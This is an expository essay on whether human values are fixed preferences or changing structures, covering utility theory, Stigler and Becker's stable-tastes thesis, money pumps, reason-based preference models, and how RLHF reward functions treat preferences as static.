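# Whether values are fixed preferences or changing, interdependent structures

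## Preferences, utility functions and values

Decision theorists and economists usually start modeling what a person wants with a ranking of options. If the ranking is orderly enough, they can replace it with a utility function, which gives every option a number, and then predict or recommend the option with the highest number. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have largely borrowed this approach. It usually treats the ranking as a settled fact about the person. Many philosophers and social scientists instead describe values such as honesty, security and friendship as distinct things that affect one another, shift over a lifetime, and explain why a person ranks the options as they do.

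Part of the dispute comes from words that the two camps use in different senses, beginning with "preference" itself.

### Preference relations

In everyday speech, a preference can be a liking, a priority or a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word more narrowly, for a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it evaluates one item relative to another. "She prefers tea to coffee" expresses a preference in this sense, unlike "tea is good".

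A preference relation collects all of one agent's comparisons. Its basic form is "x is at least as good as y", written x ≽ y. The agent strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. She is indifferent when both hold. Two conditions turn these comparisons into a ranking:

- Completeness: for any options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

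Philosophers have disputed both rules, although they look harmless. Completeness is plausible when the options are alike, such as investment portfolios. It is much less plausible when someone has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Some gaps in a ranking are harmless, because a person who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four. Other gaps may remain however long she reflects, because neither option is better and the two are not equally good either (incomparability). Most decision theorists therefore require only that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

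Indifference can fail to be transitive. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A drinker may therefore be indifferent between each cup and the next, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

If there are finitely many options and both conditions hold, there is a utility function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. At this stage the numbers represent only the order of the options, so three options ranked from worst to best could be assigned 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900.

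### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Theorists use lotteries to measure how much a person prefers one thing to another. Frank Ramsey had the idea in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its best-known form in 1944. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can have Bangkok for certain or enter a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent between the two options. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her preference scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

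This procedure presumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its prizes weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what her preferences must be like for that to be true. They must be complete and transitive over all lotteries, and they must meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if x ≽ y ≽ z, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between y and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z with probability 1 − p.
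- Independence: if x ≽ y, then for any z and any p, a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise is at least as good as one that yields y with probability p and z otherwise.

According to the theorem, a preference relation over lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pₖ u(xₖ) ≥ Σ qₖ u(xₖ),

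where pₖ and qₖ are the chances that L and M give to outcome xₖ. The function is unique up to scale and zero point: any other function u′ that works has the form u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0. Someone who prefers to put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 must put Bangkok at 4, which is the first scale multiplied by four with one added. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

So a utility of zero has no special meaning, and we cannot simply add two people's utilities together. Two travellers can have identical utility functions over the three cities even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

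The two added conditions also have critics. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Many people say they would refuse any such gamble, though they would presumably cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais published in the early 1950s. In one version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest, and many choose the $2,500. The only change is that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under either option now pay nothing under either option. Independence requires people to ignore those tickets.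 No utility function over sums of money reproduces both choices. A common explanation is that ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had $2,400 for sure, so the value of an outcome depends on what else was on offer.

### What the theorem leaves open

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the preferences come first, and the utility numbers only represent them. Economists once thought roughly the reverse, that utility was an amount of pleasure and people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure such amounts, and preference replaced utility as the basic notion.

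The four conditions do not restrict what preferences are about. Economists often take the options to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions, or ways the world might be. The choice matters because whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. The conditions also allow ugly preferences, such as wanting strangers to suffer. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, hold that expected utility theory cannot determine which preferences are acceptable.

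The theorem also assumes nothing about where preferences come from or how long they last. The relation ≽ has no time index, so someone who ranked outcomes one way in her twenties and the opposite way in her fifties could satisfy every condition at both ages. Fixed preferences are therefore a further assumption that needs its own defence.

That defence usually relies on a distinction between fundamental and derived preferences. Fundamental preferences rank fully described outcomes. Together with beliefs, they determine derived preferences, which rank actions. A shopper who thinks that fluoride prevents tooth decay prefers fluoride toothpaste. If she stops believing it, she may well drop that preference but still want healthy teeth as much as before. Everyone agrees that derived preferences change, so the dispute is about whether fundamental ones do.

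### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version, x is at least as good as y for an agent if she chooses x from some set of options that also contains y.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes how economists infer preferences from purchases at different prices. Suppose apples and pears cost one euro each, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear. She could have afforded one apple and three pears, so the economist infers that she likes the basket she chose at least as much. The next week pears cost two euros, and she buys one apple and three pears for seven euros, although her old basket would have cost six. Now each basket appears better than the other. To exclude such cases, economists impose the weak axiom of revealed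 preference, under which a person who chooses x when y is available must never choose y and reject x when both are available.

Defining preferences by choices requires only observable data, and it makes completeness nearly automatic, since people must choose something. But it has well-known difficulties. Suppose a visitor chooses to stay for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the host offers him tea or cocaine, and he goes home. He has now chosen going home over tea, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Yet he isn't confused about what he wants; he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Most philosophers therefore treat a preference as a judgement that helps to explain choices, although some have recently defended the choice-based definition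 for use in empirical economics.

### Two uses of the word "value"

Philosophers who argue about values are usually asking what is in fact good or right. The central issue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) is whether values such as happiness, liberty and friendship all reduce to a single "supervalue". Depending on their moral theory, some philosophers count basic principles as values, while others count goods such as knowledge or beauty.

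Psychologists use the word "values" to describe what matters to people. In the tradition of Shalom Schwartz, values are broad goals, such as security or achievement, that people consider more or less important and treat as guiding principles across many situations. If a survey showed that everyone in a town prized revenge, a psychologist would list revenge among the townspeople's values, but a philosopher could still deny that revenge has any value.

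Both treat a value as something a person considers important and as a reason for preferring one option to another. This makes a value more than a preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that preferences are orderings and contain no record of why someone holds them. Two patients might both prefer Dr Adams to Dr Brown, one because Adams is frank and the other because Adams is quick. Their rankings are identical, but they will disagree about a third doctor who is very frank and very slow. A defender of utility functions can reply that the options were badly described, and that a function over frankness and speed would have distinguished the patients. This reply works only for someone who already knows which features matter to them.

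AI alignment researchers often overlook the difference. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably exaggerates the tendency somewhat, because they drew it from papers that cite four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles.

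### Reward functions and human feedback

The stand-in enters AI systems through the reward function, the numerical score that developers train a system to maximise. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, which does not by itself make its answers helpful or safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a reward function to these choices, then adjust the model so its answers score higher.

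The fitting step needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose each of two answers 50% of the time if the rewards are equal. They choose the better answer about 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and about 88% if they differ by 2. The formula is a special case, with two options and β set to 1, of a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality. Under this rule, the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to β times its expected utility. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking the best option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real departures from the best choice are often systematic, as when the wording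 of a question sways the answer, whereas the rule models them all as random noise.

As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the zero point is arbitrary, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of the predictions. But here the size of the gaps comes from how consistently people choose, with no lotteries involved. If 95 raters in 100 pick the answer without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is about 2.9. If 60 in 100 pick the more careful of two medical answers, it is about 0.4. The first gap can be about seven times the second without any rater thinking that spelling matters seven times as much as care in a medical answer.

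Newer methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate reward function, though Smart and colleagues note that it still trains on preference data. Some developers use another AI model to make the comparisons.

### Four separate questions

Arguments about the nature of values often conflate four questions: whether there is one value or many, whether the worth of more of one value depends on how much there is of the others (if it doesn't, the values are separable), whether values change, and on what kind of scale, if any, they can be measured. The answer to one question mostly doesn't determine the answers to the others. A utility function doesn't answer all four, though it can seem to because it is a single, stable-looking column of numbers.

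Someone who believes in only one basic value can still reject separability. The philosopher G. E. Moore, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as a monist at the most basic level, held that there is a single property of goodness, which good things have in varying degrees. But he also held that a part's contribution to a whole can depend on what it is combined with, so the goodness of the whole need not be the sum of the goodness of its parts.

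Values can also be separable and still change. A woman might score job offers by adding one point for every thousand euros of salary and two for every free hour in the week. After the birth of a child, she might give five points for each free hour. Her values have changed, but they are still separable because she still adds the points, and the worth of a free hour does not depend on the salary.

Values can be fixed and still have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. A man might, all his life, prefer any honest course to any dishonest one and let money decide only between equally honest courses. He would not accept even a tiny risk of acting dishonestly for a larger sum, so his preferences violate continuity. One can rank his options, but one cannot use lotteries to measure the distances between them.

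Whether values can be measured is also confused with how many values there are. Smart and colleagues score the two questions separately when they classify papers, but they describe monism as the view that a single value explains all others and can be ordered on "a cardinal scale or a hierarchy of ends", which builds some measurement into the definition. An architect comparing designs can measure cost in euros and fire safety in the minutes it takes to empty the building. Both scales are cardinal, but neither determines how many euros a minute saved is worth.

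## The case for fixed preferences

A commuter can cycle to work or take the bus. Suppose she gives a dry ride a utility of 10, a wet ride 0 and the bus 6. When she thinks the chance of rain is 20%, cycling has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she cycles. Then a forecast raises the chance to 60%. The expected utility of cycling drops to 4, and she takes the bus. Her preference between the two actions has reversed, although she likes dry rides, wet rides and buses as much as before.

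The standard model explains every change of mind this way, with information altering derived preferences but not fundamental ones. Keeping fundamental preferences fixed lets a theorist calculate what information is worth. If the commuter knew each morning whether it would rain, she could cycle on dry days and take the bus on wet ones, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 1.2 units to her. If reading forecasts also made her fonder of buses, her scales before and after reading could give different values for the forecast.

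Some changes are harder to trace to information. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed that people who hear good music tend to want more of it, and he attributed this to a change in the listener. Anyone who thinks that fundamental preferences never change must explain this pattern another way.

### Music without a change of taste

Stigler and Becker (1977), both at the University of Chicago, proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes, their word for fundamental preferences, as stable over time and similar in everyone. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and look the same to all of us. Only the claim about stability bears on whether one person's values are fixed, since someone could have the same eccentric tastes all her life.

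Their argument depends on separating what people buy from what they want. A household buys market goods such as coal or concert tickets, and combines them with time and skill to produce warmth or enjoyment. Stigler and Becker call these products "commodities", and in their theory utility depends on commodities alone. For a music lover the utility function is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she produces and Z is everything else. She produces appreciation from the hours she listens, t, and her "music capital", S, which is the ear and the knowledge she has built up:

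M = f(t, S).

More capital makes each hour of listening more productive. Her capital depends on her education and on how much appreciation she has already produced, so listening now makes later listening more rewarding.

Appreciation has no market price, but it has a shadow price, which is what one more unit costs her to produce. If she could earn €20 in an hour, and an hour of listening yields one unit, a unit costs €20. If her music capital doubles, so that an hour yields two units, the shadow price falls to €10.

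Stigler and Becker leave their functions general, but a simple example shows how their explanation works. Let the listener's utility function be U = 80√M + Z throughout her life, with Z measured in euros. An extra unit of appreciation is then worth 40/√M euros to her, and she listens until that value falls to the price. At €20 she wants 4 units a week, which take four hours. At €10 she wants 16 units, which take eight hours. Her utility function is the same as before, though her friends would say she has acquired a taste for music.

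Listening time need not rise. Another listener has the function U = Z − 320/M. He also wants 4 units at €20, but at €10 he wants only about 5.7, which he can now produce in less than three hours. Elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity wanted rises when the price falls by one per cent. Hers is 2 and his is 1/2. In this example, doubling the capital increases listening time only if the elasticity is above 1. Stigler and Becker expected their general version of this result to surprise readers, because it implies that music is more habit-forming for people who respond more to its price.

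The full shadow price also includes a discount for future benefits, because each unit of appreciation adds to the listener's capital and saves her time later. The saving is large at twenty and close to zero near the end of life, so young people have a reason to put more hours into music than their present enjoyment would justify. People have less reason to maintain their ear as they age, and Stigler and Becker conclude that attachment to music may be stronger in the young.

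### Heroin, advertising and fashion

For harmful addictions the process runs in reverse. A heroin user produces a commodity that Stigler and Becker call euphoria, and each use reduces the capital he needs to produce it. Suppose a dose costs €20 and at first yields one unit of euphoria, and his demand is like the second listener's. He takes 4 doses a week. Once his capital has halved, a dose yields only half a unit, so a unit costs €40. He now wants only 2.8 units a week, but he needs 5.7 doses to produce them. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, although his utility function hasn't changed.

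Stigler and Becker argue that heroin is addictive for people whose demand for euphoria was already insensitive to price, whereas many people think addiction causes the insensitivity. They also conclude that if a user correctly foresaw the consequences and took heroin anyway, his utility is higher than if someone had stopped him. That conclusion depends heavily on tastes being fixed. If heroin changes what the user fundamentally wants, whether stopping him would have helped may depend on whether we use his utility function from before the first dose or from a year later.

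Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. They reply to John Kenneth Galbraith that it changes what people believe they get for their money, whereas he had argued that its central function is to create desires. An advertisement might convince a man that a coat brings twice as much prestige as he had thought. Whether or not the advertisement is accurate, he now believes prestige costs half as much, and he buys the coat to satisfy a desire he already had.

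Stigler and Becker explain even fashion, apparently the hardest case for stable tastes, by treating social distinction as the commodity people want. A coat provides distinction only while it is new in a way that others will soon approve, so a person with a constant desire for distinction has to keep changing coats, discarding ones they loved two years earlier. They add that when some people gain distinction, others lose it and must make more effort to catch up. They therefore expect people in rich countries to attend more to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are identical.

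### What a money pump shows

Another argument for the standard model is based on coherence. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) illustrates it with an academic choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to her than the difference in rank.

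Suppose a job candidate prefers an assistant professorship to a full professorship, an associate professorship to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the offers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces this argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. No utility function can represent her preferences, since the number for the full professorship would have to be higher than itself.

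An obvious reply is that if she knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last one, and she will take the assistant post and refuse the next trade. Gustafsson accepts that this defeats the simple version and describes another that works on people who think ahead. The dean first offers to let her keep the full professorship permanently for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for the associate post. If she refuses that too, he will offer the assistant post.

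She knows that at the last offer she would take the assistant post, because she prefers it to the full professorship. So at the second offer she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping the full professorship for a small fee and ending up with the associate post. She prefers the full professorship even after the fee, so she pays. If she had refused every offer, she would have kept it without paying.

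This is good evidence that cyclic preferences are a defect, at least for someone who may meet such a dean. Gustafsson also builds money pumps against incomplete preferences, which raise separate difficulties. But the argument provides little support for preferences that stay fixed over time, because Gustafsson stipulates that the agent's preferences remain constant while she trades. It tests whether a set of preferences is coherent at one time.

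An observer must assume fixed preferences to diagnose a cycle. If the academic had made the three swaps ten years apart, she would have paid the same $60, but she might have changed her mind each time without having cyclic preferences at any age. Someone who can foresee another person's changes of mind might also profit from them, but we would need a separate argument to show that this makes the changes irrational.

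### Can every change of taste become a change in a stock?

The case for stability over time therefore depends mostly on explanations like the one about music, and on whether a theorist could give one for every case.

If we can invent stocks freely, we can describe any change of taste using fixed preferences. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee in January and coffee to tea in February, with utility functions u₁ and u₂ respectively. We can define a single function U(drink, S), where S is his stock of "coffee capital", that equals u₁ when S is 1 and u₂ when S is 2. If we then suppose that S rose from 1 to 2 on the last night of January, U never changes and fits all his choices. The same method works for any sequence of tastes, so it excludes nothing and only relabels the change of taste as a change in capital.

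Music capital is a more serious proposal because it has to come from past listening and education and make an hour of listening more productive. A psychologist could check part of this, for example by testing whether people who now listen to more music than they used to have also become better at telling performances apart. If they haven't, that would count against the explanation.

Other cases are harder for the method to explain. An experienced climber might see a stranger fall and never want to climb again, even though she already knew the accident statistics and has learned nothing new about her own risk. After years of practice her climbing capital is at its peak, so she should get more out of each climb than ever. A defender of fixed tastes can say that she has acquired a stock of dread, or that she has now learned what a fall looks like. Either might be true. But information can give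 a person a reason to choose differently given what she already wants, or it can simply cause her to want something else. Knowing that the climber learned something before she changed doesn't settle which of these happened.

The money pump raises the same redescription problem. The academic could say that "a full professorship I paid for when I could have had it free" is a different outcome from "a full professorship with slightly less money", and that her preferences never required her to choose it. Gustafsson replies that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no sequence of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. Stigler and Becker have no comparable rule for deciding which stocks a theorist may introduce.

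A journal referee raised much the same worry before publication. In April 1976 the editor of the *American Economic Review* wrote to the two economists that he and the referee liked the paper, especially the part on advertising, but that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did "not appear to generate any conceptually refutable hypotheses". His letter also gave the paper a mock subtitle, which said that there is no arguing over differences in household production functions. The joke has a point, because if two people with the same tastes turn listening into appreciation at very different rates, much of what we ordinarily call a difference in taste is being described as a difference in production functions.

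The published article contains some testable claims. Stigler and Becker predict, for instance, that a tax will reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good only slightly and the use of a beneficially addictive one much more. They also suggest using the elasticity of demand to tell harmful addictions from beneficial ones. But a researcher who did that would be nearly guaranteed to confirm the prediction about taxes, because she would have classed goods as harmful when their users responded little to price. To test the prediction, she would need separate evidence that past use lowers the effect of a dose. A pharmacologist could provide that for heroin, but it is harder to see who could measure a stock of social distinction.

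Stigler and Becker say that the thesis of stable tastes "does not permit of direct proof", and they ask economists to judge it by its results. Explaining falling church attendance by a change in taste leaves an economist with nothing to investigate. If she assumes stable tastes, she must keep looking for a change in prices, incomes or skills, and standard theory limits what she can say about those. Near the end, Stigler and Becker call the hypothesis "trivial", in the sense that it only tells economists to apply ordinary economic logic as far as they can.

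This is a good argument for looking at prices before attributing behavior to tastes, but a weaker argument that tastes never change, since the search for a price explanation can be worthwhile and still fail. Stigler and Becker also claim that no other approach is comparably general. That cannot be literally right, because a model in which tastes may change includes the fixed-taste model as a special case. The advantage of assuming fixed tastes is simplicity, and its size depends on how many stocks a theorist has to add to the model to keep tastes fixed.

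Stigler and Becker acknowledge some drawbacks of assuming that tastes are stable and identical. The assumption does not explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and they say they would welcome an explanation. In a footnote they observe that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply a discount rate of zero, so that nobody would care less about a pleasure merely because it was further off. Most people would think that very few of their acquaintances are this patient. Stigler and Becker accept the implication and say they know of no significant behaviour that economists have explained by impatience of this kind.

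### Three models of a change of mind

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines how much behaviour fixed tastes can explain by asking what a theorist must hold constant. He compares three models, each of which allows more of an agent's mind to change than the one before. Each model gives a different explanation of why the commuter leaves her bicycle at home.

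The classical conditioning model is the strictest form of the standard model. When a person looks out of the window and learns that it is raining, her expected utility of cycling falls from 8 to 0. Her fundamental desires stay the same, and so do her underlying beliefs, such as how wet a cyclist gets in the rain.

The Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also lets her beliefs shift when she has learned nothing for certain. The sky looks dark, and her estimate of the chance of rain goes from 20% to 60%. Cycling is now worth 4, less than the bus, but her fundamental desires are still fixed.

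Generalised conditioning, the third model, allows her desires to change as well. The chance of rain is still 20% and cycling is still worth 8, but over the past month she has come to enjoy reading on the bus, which is now worth 9. Bradley describes this model as allowing changes in information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires. If her desires stay the same, it reduces to the Jeffrey model, and if she also learns something for certain, it reduces to the classical one.

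In all three models the commuter takes the bus, so we cannot tell from a single morning's choice which is right. More observations would help. If she still takes the bus on cloudless days, rain was probably not the reason. A defender of fixed tastes could then explain her choice by a growing stock of "bus-reading capital", and might be right. Bradley answers that when theorists add assumptions about belief to keep tastes constant, those assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

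Generalised conditioning doesn't explain where a new desire comes from. The theorist puts in the commuter's new liking for the bus, and the model calculates how her other preferences must adjust to stay consistent with it. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and argues that it neglects an important mechanism of change. So a defender of fixed tastes can fairly call the rival theory unfinished, whereas Stigler and Becker at least tried to explain why the music lover listens more.

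### Fixed preferences in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers adopted the assumption of a fixed preference ranking, often without discussing the arguments for it. The reward function that developers usually fit in RLHF doesn't take the date of a judgment as an input. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a formal answer to a chatty one in the first half of a project, and only 20% do in the second half. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first batch alone gives the formal answer a reward about 1.4 higher than the chatty one, and the second batch alone gives the chatty answer the same advantage. If the batches are equal in size and the developer pools them, the two answers get the same reward, just as they would if the raters had been indifferent throughout.

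Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common such assumptions are in 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. At least two annotators scored each paper against a list of questions, and their level of agreement matters almost as much as the findings.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
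| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The figures for preferences and utility maximisation are both fairly solid. The utility maximisation figure is less surprising than it looks, because RLHF consists of fitting a reward and maximising it, and the sample leans towards work on RLHF. Smart and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising.

The figure for static values is much weaker. Annotators gave the same answer only about half the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.13, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also counted a paper as static if it didn't explain how values change, so a paper that never mentioned the subject could be grouped with one that denied any change. Smart and colleagues describe agreement as averaging around 85% overall, but the fifteen figures they list average about 70%. Their survey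 doesn't show how many alignment researchers believe that values are fixed, and it doesn't cover what the field has done since 2024.

Even researchers who accept Stigler and Becker's argument should be careful about applying it to a reward function. Stigler and Becker hold tastes fixed over commodities such as music appreciation, but they expect choices among market goods to change whenever skills, beliefs or prices do. The answers that raters compare in RLHF resemble market goods more than commodities. For example, a beginner who asks an AI system for help with programming might prefer a long answer that explains every line, and a year later prefer three lines of code. She may have always wanted to understand the program with as little effort as possible, while her programming skill grew. A fixed utility function over understanding and effort could describe her in both years, whereas a reward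 function whose only inputs are the request and the answer would have to change.

Developers could give the reward function more inputs, such as the user's level of experience. They can also defend a fixed reward as an approximation. Smart and colleagues found papers that acknowledge that values evolve but still treat them as static. This is reasonable if values change little between retrainings. If the share of raters who prefer the formal answer falls from 80% to 78% over a year, the reward gap should fall from about 1.39 to 1.27. Developers who collect new comparisons every year would hardly notice the error.

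Two passages that Smart and colleagues quote as signs of neglect can also support this defence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes its approach as agnostic about ethical theories and users' preferences, provided that people can supply enough feedback. On that view, developers can respond to a change in values by collecting more feedback, without a theory of what caused it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) assumes that developers need not settle hard philosophical questions about values before they can align a very capable AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. For example, an assistant does not need to keep up with its users' changing taste in prose to refuse to help with a mass poisoning.

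This defence is strongest for broad prohibitions that almost everyone continues to accept. It is weaker for advice about careers, money or family, where one person's priorities can reverse in a few months while the average across thousands of raters barely changes. Retraining on new comparisons would correct the average but would not show developers which users had changed. It also assumes that the new comparisons are an independent check. If the programmer learned to like short answers because the assistant kept giving them, her later choices partly reflect the earlier reward function.

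## Values as the reasons behind preferences

Bradley's model allows the commuter to start liking the bus, but the theorist has to add the new liking as an assumption. To explain such a change, Dietrich and List (2013) proposed in *Where do preferences come from?* that a person ranks options by those of their properties that currently matter to her. Her ranking can therefore change when different properties begin to matter. On this view, values are closer to the reasons that produce preferences than to the preferences themselves.

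### How properties produce a ranking

The model starts with a set of options, such as cakes or cars, and a set of properties that each option either has or lacks, such as being cheap. At any moment, only some of these properties motivate the person. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient, and their set, M, the person's motivational state. After suffering from gallstones, for example, someone may choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

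The other ingredient is a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties instead of options. If M(x) stands for the salient properties that option x has, the rule is

x ≽ y in state M exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

Dietrich and List illustrate the rule with four cakes. One is sweet and healthy, one is only healthy, one is only sweet, and one is neither. Their imagined eater weighs the properties like this, with ∅ standing for no properties at all:

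{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > ∅.

Both properties, either one, or neither may be salient to her, so she has four possible motivational states. In the table, ≻ means strict preference and ∼ means indifference.

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | both ≻ only healthy ≻ only sweet ≻ neither |
| Sweet | both ∼ only sweet ≻ only healthy ∼ neither |
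| Healthy | both ∼ only healthy ≻ only sweet ∼ neither |
| None | both ∼ only healthy ∼ only sweet ∼ neither |

Suppose someone is choosing between a cake that is only sweet and one that is only healthy. When both properties are salient, she compares {sweet} with {healthy} and prefers the healthy cake. When only sweetness is salient, the healthy cake has no salient properties, so she compares {sweet} with ∅ and prefers the sweet cake. When only health is salient, she prefers the healthy cake, and when nothing is salient, she doesn't mind which she gets. Her preferences change even though she learns nothing new about either cake and her weighing relation stays the same.

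The same device can change how people play a game. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player ranks outcomes by the sum of the payoffs that are salient to her. If only her own payoff is salient, she does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both payoffs are salient, she cooperates, because cooperating gives a total of 4 instead of 3 when the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects.

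### Two axioms and a theorem

A person has a separate ranking for each motivational state, and one weighing relation might not be able to generate all of them. Dietrich and List prove that one can if her preferences meet two axioms:

- If two options have the same salient properties, she is indifferent between them.
- If more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options does not change.

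The theorem also requires that whenever two sets of properties are possible motivational states for her, the set of properties they have in common is a possible state too. Given that condition, her preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation produces them all.

An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose sweetness can be salient to an eater together with health or together with cheapness, but never alone. She is choosing between a sweet cake and a plain one, both unhealthy and expensive. She prefers the sweet cake when sweetness and health are salient, and the plain one when sweetness and cheapness are. In both states the weighing relation compares {sweet} with ∅, so it would have to rank them in opposite ways. The second axiom doesn't forbid this, because neither state extends the other. If sweetness could be salient alone, the axiom would forbid it,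 because adding health or cheapness to that state could not change her preference between two cakes that are neither healthy nor cheap.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, consider an apparent counterexample to the second axiom. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Then he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which gives him a more refined attitude to food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. They answer that the sophistication of the food has also become salient to him, and the vegan restaurant has that property. That may be right, but a theorist could defend the axiom against almost any counterexample by positing another salient property.

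The weighing relation ranks whole combinations of properties, so the effect of one property can depend on which others are present. Adding up points for each property is a special case, and giving two points for health and one for sweetness would reproduce every ranking in the cake table.

The weighing relation can be circular even when the person's preferences are transitive in every state. Dietrich and List imagine three cars, each with exactly two of three properties: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green, and a hybrid that is big and green. A buyer could weigh fast above big, big above green, and green above fast. No car has just one of these properties, so this circle doesn't affect her preferences when all three properties are salient. But suppose that each time she compares two cars, only the properties on which they differ are salient. She will then prefer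 the Beetle to the hybrid, the hybrid to the Hummer, and the Hummer to the Beetle, so a dealer could sell her cars in the same way that the dean sold contracts to the academic. If the market also offered cars with only one of the properties or none, her transitive preferences with all three salient would require the weighing relation to be transitive too.

### What stays fixed

The model lies between the rival views. In it, a person's preferences over fully described outcomes can change without new information, a possibility Stigler and Becker denied. But the weighing relation underlying those preferences stays fixed, much as tastes did for Stigler and Becker.

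This suggests another explanation of why the climber gave up after watching a stranger fall, which is that the accident made salient a danger she already knew about. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) gives similar cases, such as a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity.

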